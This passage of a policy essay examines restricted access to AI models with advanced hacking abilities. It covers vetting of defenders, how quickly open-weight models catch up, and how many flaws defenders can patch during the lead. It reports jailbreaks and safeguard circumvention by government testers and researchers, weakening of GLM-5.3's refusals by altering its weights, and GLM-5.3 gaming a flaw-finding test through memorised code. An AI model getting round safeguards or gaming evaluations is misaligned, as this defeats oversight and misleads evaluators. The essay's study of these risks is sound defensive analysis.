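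One worry is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The conditions partly address this, since someone who uses a jailbreak to steal from a bank is not acting in good faith, and independent vetting should keep out many impostors. Some would still get through, so companies would probably still want to block the most dangerous requests from researchers' accounts. A safe harbour would also not help people who cannot get the model at all. It lets a researcher test Fable's public safeguards without fear, but does not give them Mythos with the safeguards off.

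### Companies as gatekeepers

Critics of selective access object that a few AI companies now help decide who can defend themselves well. This power invites favouritism, and the companies have interests of their own. Google sells security products and also chooses which security firms get its restricted models. It may choose fairly, but a competitor it rejected would have good reason to wonder whether the decision was fair.

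The companies can reply that somebody has to choose who gets access. If they gave everyone a model that writes working exploits, they would be making a decision for every hospital and bank that criminals then attacked. This is a convincing answer to people who want no restrictions at all, but a weaker one to those who accept restrictions and want clear criteria, reasons for refusals and a way to appeal. Anthropic has published fairly detailed criteria for its tiers. Google names the kinds of organisation it favours and says it checks applicants' security history and record of ethical behaviour, which leaves more to the company's judgement.

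### Who is left out

A related complaint is that the schemes favour large firms. Ee and Kraprayoon describe Glasswing's first members as mostly large American companies. Starting with them makes sense for common software, but it does less for organisations that run old or specialised systems.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on "trailing-edge" organisations, which lag behind their peers in security. Ee and Kraprayoon include many hospitals, utilities and port authorities in this group. These organisations have relied partly on human attackers being few and having more attractive targets, and cheap AI attacks could end that protection.

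Vetting makes this problem harder to solve. The more dangerous a model is, the more a developer needs to know that an applicant can keep it secure, and organisations that lag behind on security are the least able to show this. A small hospital that most needs the help may therefore have the weakest application. A developer could instead give the model to companies that already manage security for many small organisations, which would protect the hospital without requiring it to run anything, but would also give large security companies still more business.

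Access for independent researchers varies by company. OpenAI and Anthropic accept individuals at their lower tiers, but not for their least restricted models. Google's published checks for Fairwind concern organisations.

People in poorer countries have even fewer options. Ee and Kraprayoon note that OpenAI has proposed extending trusted access to allied democracies over time, which would help France and Japan more than Bolivia or Chad. Many important computer systems are outside the United States and its allies, and attackers can use a poorly defended country as a base for reaching others.

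Open weights avoid the need for anyone's approval, but they don't by themselves make a model usable. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes that a model can have an open licence and stay out of reach because the data, computers and expertise needed to use it are elsewhere. He adds that no AI system has yet been formally recognised as a digital public good, a status for open technology that serves development. Mistral Large 4 illustrates the need for computers. Its weights are free to download, but every example in Mistral's instructions uses eight specialised processors. A university in a poor country might do better with free hosted access than with weights it cannot run, if the company accepts its application and doesn't later withdraw the offer.

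### Nobody checks the admissions

No independent body reviews whom these companies admit. Outside experts test the models and sometimes the safeguards, but the company alone usually decides on each applicant. The US government helps decide who gets access to Anthropic's top tier. This adds a second opinion but little independence, because the government also uses such models and has been in a dispute with Anthropic.

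In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt consider Glasswing and OpenAI's programme important but limited, and want the federal government to lead an expansion. The government could reach utilities and hospitals that no AI company would think to invite, and pay for help they cannot afford. However, the events of June 2026 show the risk of giving officials this power without rules. Allies and adversaries alike lost access, and the White House later kept its criteria for trusted partners secret.

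A firm that Anthropic turns down can currently only ask Anthropic again. The neutral board that Stanford researchers have proposed would be more independent than either a company or a ministry, but it would need experts with access to confidential information, and companies might not accept its decisions. As a smaller step, each company could publish how many applications it receives, accepts and refuses, by country and type of organisation. Outsiders could then see whether small or foreign applicants are refused unusually often, without the company having to name anyone.

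## How long a restriction lasts

A company can choose who gets a model early, but it has much less control over how long those users stay ahead. OpenAI chose when to publish GPT-2, for example, but could not stop two students from publishing a copy first. A restriction can also stay in force after it has stopped working. Google still refuses to give drug companies AlphaFold 3's weights, though since November 2024 they have been able to use Boltz-1, which is about as accurate.

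Some restrictions end because the developer lifts them. Others lose their effect when a rival releases an equally capable model, an open-weight model catches up, a copy of the model or a login leaks, or users get past the safeguards. Governments can also intervene, though in June 2026 the US government tightened Anthropic's restrictions before loosening them.

| Case | What ended or weakened the restriction | How long it took |
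|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Students published an equal, then OpenAI lifted the restriction | Six months, then nearly nine |
| LLaMA | A copy leaked | About a week |
| AlphaFold 3 | Others built equals, and DeepMind gave academics the weights | Four to six months |
| gpt-oss and Evo 2 | Users with the right data and skills may be able to train missing abilities back in | No fixed time |
| Muse Spark | Meta published the weights of a later version | Six months |
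| Claude Mythos Preview | Outsiders got in, then a rival and an open-weight model each matched it on one test | Less than a day, 16 days and just under five months |
| Fable 5 | Researchers got past some safeguards, then the government intervened | Three days |
| OpenAI's Cyber models | OpenAI still vets users, though some open-weight models accept similar requests | Still in force |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI lifted the restriction after talks with the government | 13 days |

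The fastest failures were not always the worst, since the LLaMA leak took longer than the Mythos Preview intrusion but did more lasting damage.

Safeguards can also fail gradually as attackers find better methods. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

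### How far open models trail

A restriction is hardest to restore once an equally capable open-weight model is available, so several groups have measured how long open models take to catch up. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap grew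 to six months.

The true gap may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Epoch also leaves out models without enough public results, which can include the ones companies restrict most. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's estimate of four months, the true gap would be nearly eight months. But according to the same analysis, outside companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

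General ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability, which AISI measured directly in July. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack. It then found older closed models that had done about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On one simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far on that network as a model released seven months earlier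 that was not among the best even then.

AISI calls this gap preparation time for defenders. It thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them. It also gave less weight to the network results, which came from only a few simulations. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long attack attempt cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

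Other estimates of the hacking gap are similar. CAISI, the American government's evaluator, also found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had about the same hacking ability as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Lyptus Research put the gap at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, so by its figures the best open models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

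The most recent estimate, published by Epoch AI on 16 October, puts open models six to seven months behind in hacking. This doesn't show that the gap has grown since July, because Epoch and AISI used different tests and GLM-5.3 had replaced GLM-5.2 as the leading open model. The estimates support a lead of roughly half a year, but they don't show whether it is shrinking.

### A rival after 16 days

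Closed rivals can catch up much sooner. One AISI simulation, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). By then, Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts in a further test.

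Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models. If two equally good models completed nine of 20 attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 6 against 3 more than a third of the time. The results do show that Anthropic was not the only company whose model could complete such an attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI drew a similar conclusion, saying that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

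Mythos Preview kept a clearer lead in writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and found the model to be a major advance. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the article, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. The summary also calls the gain in finding flaws unclear, because Glasswing's members were also spending much more on looking for them.

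GPT-5.5 also did not end the defenders' lead over attackers as an equally capable open-weight model would have. OpenAI hosted it, so attackers had to get past the safeguards or obtain trusted access.

### GLM-5.3 catches up on one test

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected security partners had access at first. Attackers had fewer obstacles once Z.ai published the weights. The reporters Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

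Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but could enforce this only on copies it hosted. Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and found that altering the weights could weaken its refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities.

Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By this measure, an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview just under five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic also had a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combine two known flaws into an exploit. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

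Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in warning about open ones, but other evidence also suggests that GLM-5.3 is a capable attacker. The security company Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios. It refused none and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

GLM-5.3 also may not equal Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular tested the model's ability to find flaws planted in open-source code, and that code it remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. ExploitBench uses known flaws in Chrome, so remembering training data could have helped there too. Epoch's October estimate also suggests a longer lead, because six or seven months before GLM-5.3's August release is January or February, before Anthropic announced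 Mythos Preview.

### What five months of repairs can close

A lead is useful to defenders only if they repair flaws before it ends. The share of known flaws they can close is the number of months they have, multiplied by the number of flaws they fix each month, and divided by the number of known flaws. A rough calculation for Glasswing needs four assumptions:

- The lead lasts five months, based on the ExploitBench comparison with GLM-5.3.
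- Defenders fix 1,550 flaws a month. This is the 9,300 patches reported by October spread evenly over six months, with one flaw per patch.
- There are 134,500 flaws, the total reported by October, and defenders know about all of them from the start.
- Each patch protects every user as soon as it comes out.

On these assumptions, defenders fix 7,750 flaws, or 5.8% of the total, before the lead ends. At the same speed, they would need three and a half years to fix half of the total. The following table changes one assumption at a time.

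| Change | Share closed in time |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8% |
| The lead lasts four months | 4.6% |
| The lead lasts seven months | 8.1% |
| Users take a month to install each patch | 4.6% |
| Defenders fixed twice as many flaws as they reported | 11.5% |
| Only the 33,000 flaws rated high or critical matter, and every patch fixed one of them | 23.5% |
| Defenders fix flaws 14 times faster | 81% |

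The last row is an optimistic upper limit based on Mozilla. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times its earlier monthly average. The 1,550 a month already includes work by organisations using Mythos Preview, so they are very unlikely to all speed up by another 14 times.

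Doubling the lead has the same effect as doubling the speed of repair, but repair speed matters more because it can vary much more. The longest lead in the table is less than twice the shortest, and at the original repair speed even a full year would let defenders close only 14% of the flaws. An organisation that doubles its repair staff may therefore gain more than one that gets the model a month or two earlier.

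Every flaw counts equally in these percentages, though a flaw in Firefox may expose millions of people and one in a little-used program may affect very few. Defenders who fix the most dangerous flaws first can remove much more than 5.8% of the risk.

### When finding outruns fixing

If Glasswing's members had found twice as many flaws and repaired the same number, the share repaired would have fallen to 2.9%. Their software would have been no less secure, because the extra flaws already existed. So a falling percentage is not a good argument against giving defenders a head start.

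The stronger objection is that searching stops helping once the people making repairs have no time to spare. After that, each extra month with the model mostly adds to the list of unrepaired flaws. Reading the new reports takes time away from repairs, and a thief who stole the list would not have to search for the flaws. Some maintainers had this problem when they asked Anthropic to slow down.

Patches also give attackers information. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This delay helps less now because, according to Anthropic, AI models have largely removed the need for rare expertise to turn a patch into an attack. A rush of patches could therefore protect people who update quickly but put slower updaters at greater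 risk.

Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, written in June after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about AI-assisted attacks. He thinks the agencies believe that no one can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users any longer. Even if he is right about the long run, a restriction of a few months can still allow enough time to fix the most important programs.

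Mozilla is the best example of a defender that used the time well. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* admits that a team may have to put everything else aside to do the work, but says that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla used to think eliminating exploits was unrealistic, so it tried only to make them very expensive. It credits its recent progress both to the models and to better methods of directing them and filtering out false alarms. Those methods should help other defenders deal with a flood of reports.

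But Mozilla has a paid security team and can send updates directly to its users. A volunteer maintainer may have neither the time nor the money to do the same, and a power company may have to wait for a supplier to repair its equipment. Quick, temporary protection may be more realistic for them. Readers' comments on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) mention virtual patching, which blocks attacks on a flaw before they reach the vulnerable program.

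Some outsiders think the head start was worthwhile even though many flaws remain unfixed. jyn.dev's *A year to fix security*, a blog post warning about how easily people can now run GLM-5.3-Flash for attacks, says that Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak did "a lot of good" by getting flaws fixed first. Nobody has measured how many attacks those fixes prevented.

### The lead moves to newer models

By the time an open model matches a restricted one, the developer often has a better model that approved defenders can use. They can check new code with it before release, which is easier than repairing old code already on millions of machines. Attackers with an open model may be several months behind defenders for as long as the gap between open and restricted models lasts.

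However, each new model can make a well-defended network easier to attack. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had made hard to break into. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

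GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. OpenAI had released Sol to the public less than two months before it began releasing Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and the network had no security staff to respond to the attack. Some Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. So the results don't mean that Astra could break into any well-defended company. But AISI thinks that larger budgets or a human guiding the model could produce better results.

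If open models stay four to seven months behind closed models, an open model could match Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that the gap it had measured was no basis for predicting whether open models would repeat the large jumps closed models had made since April.
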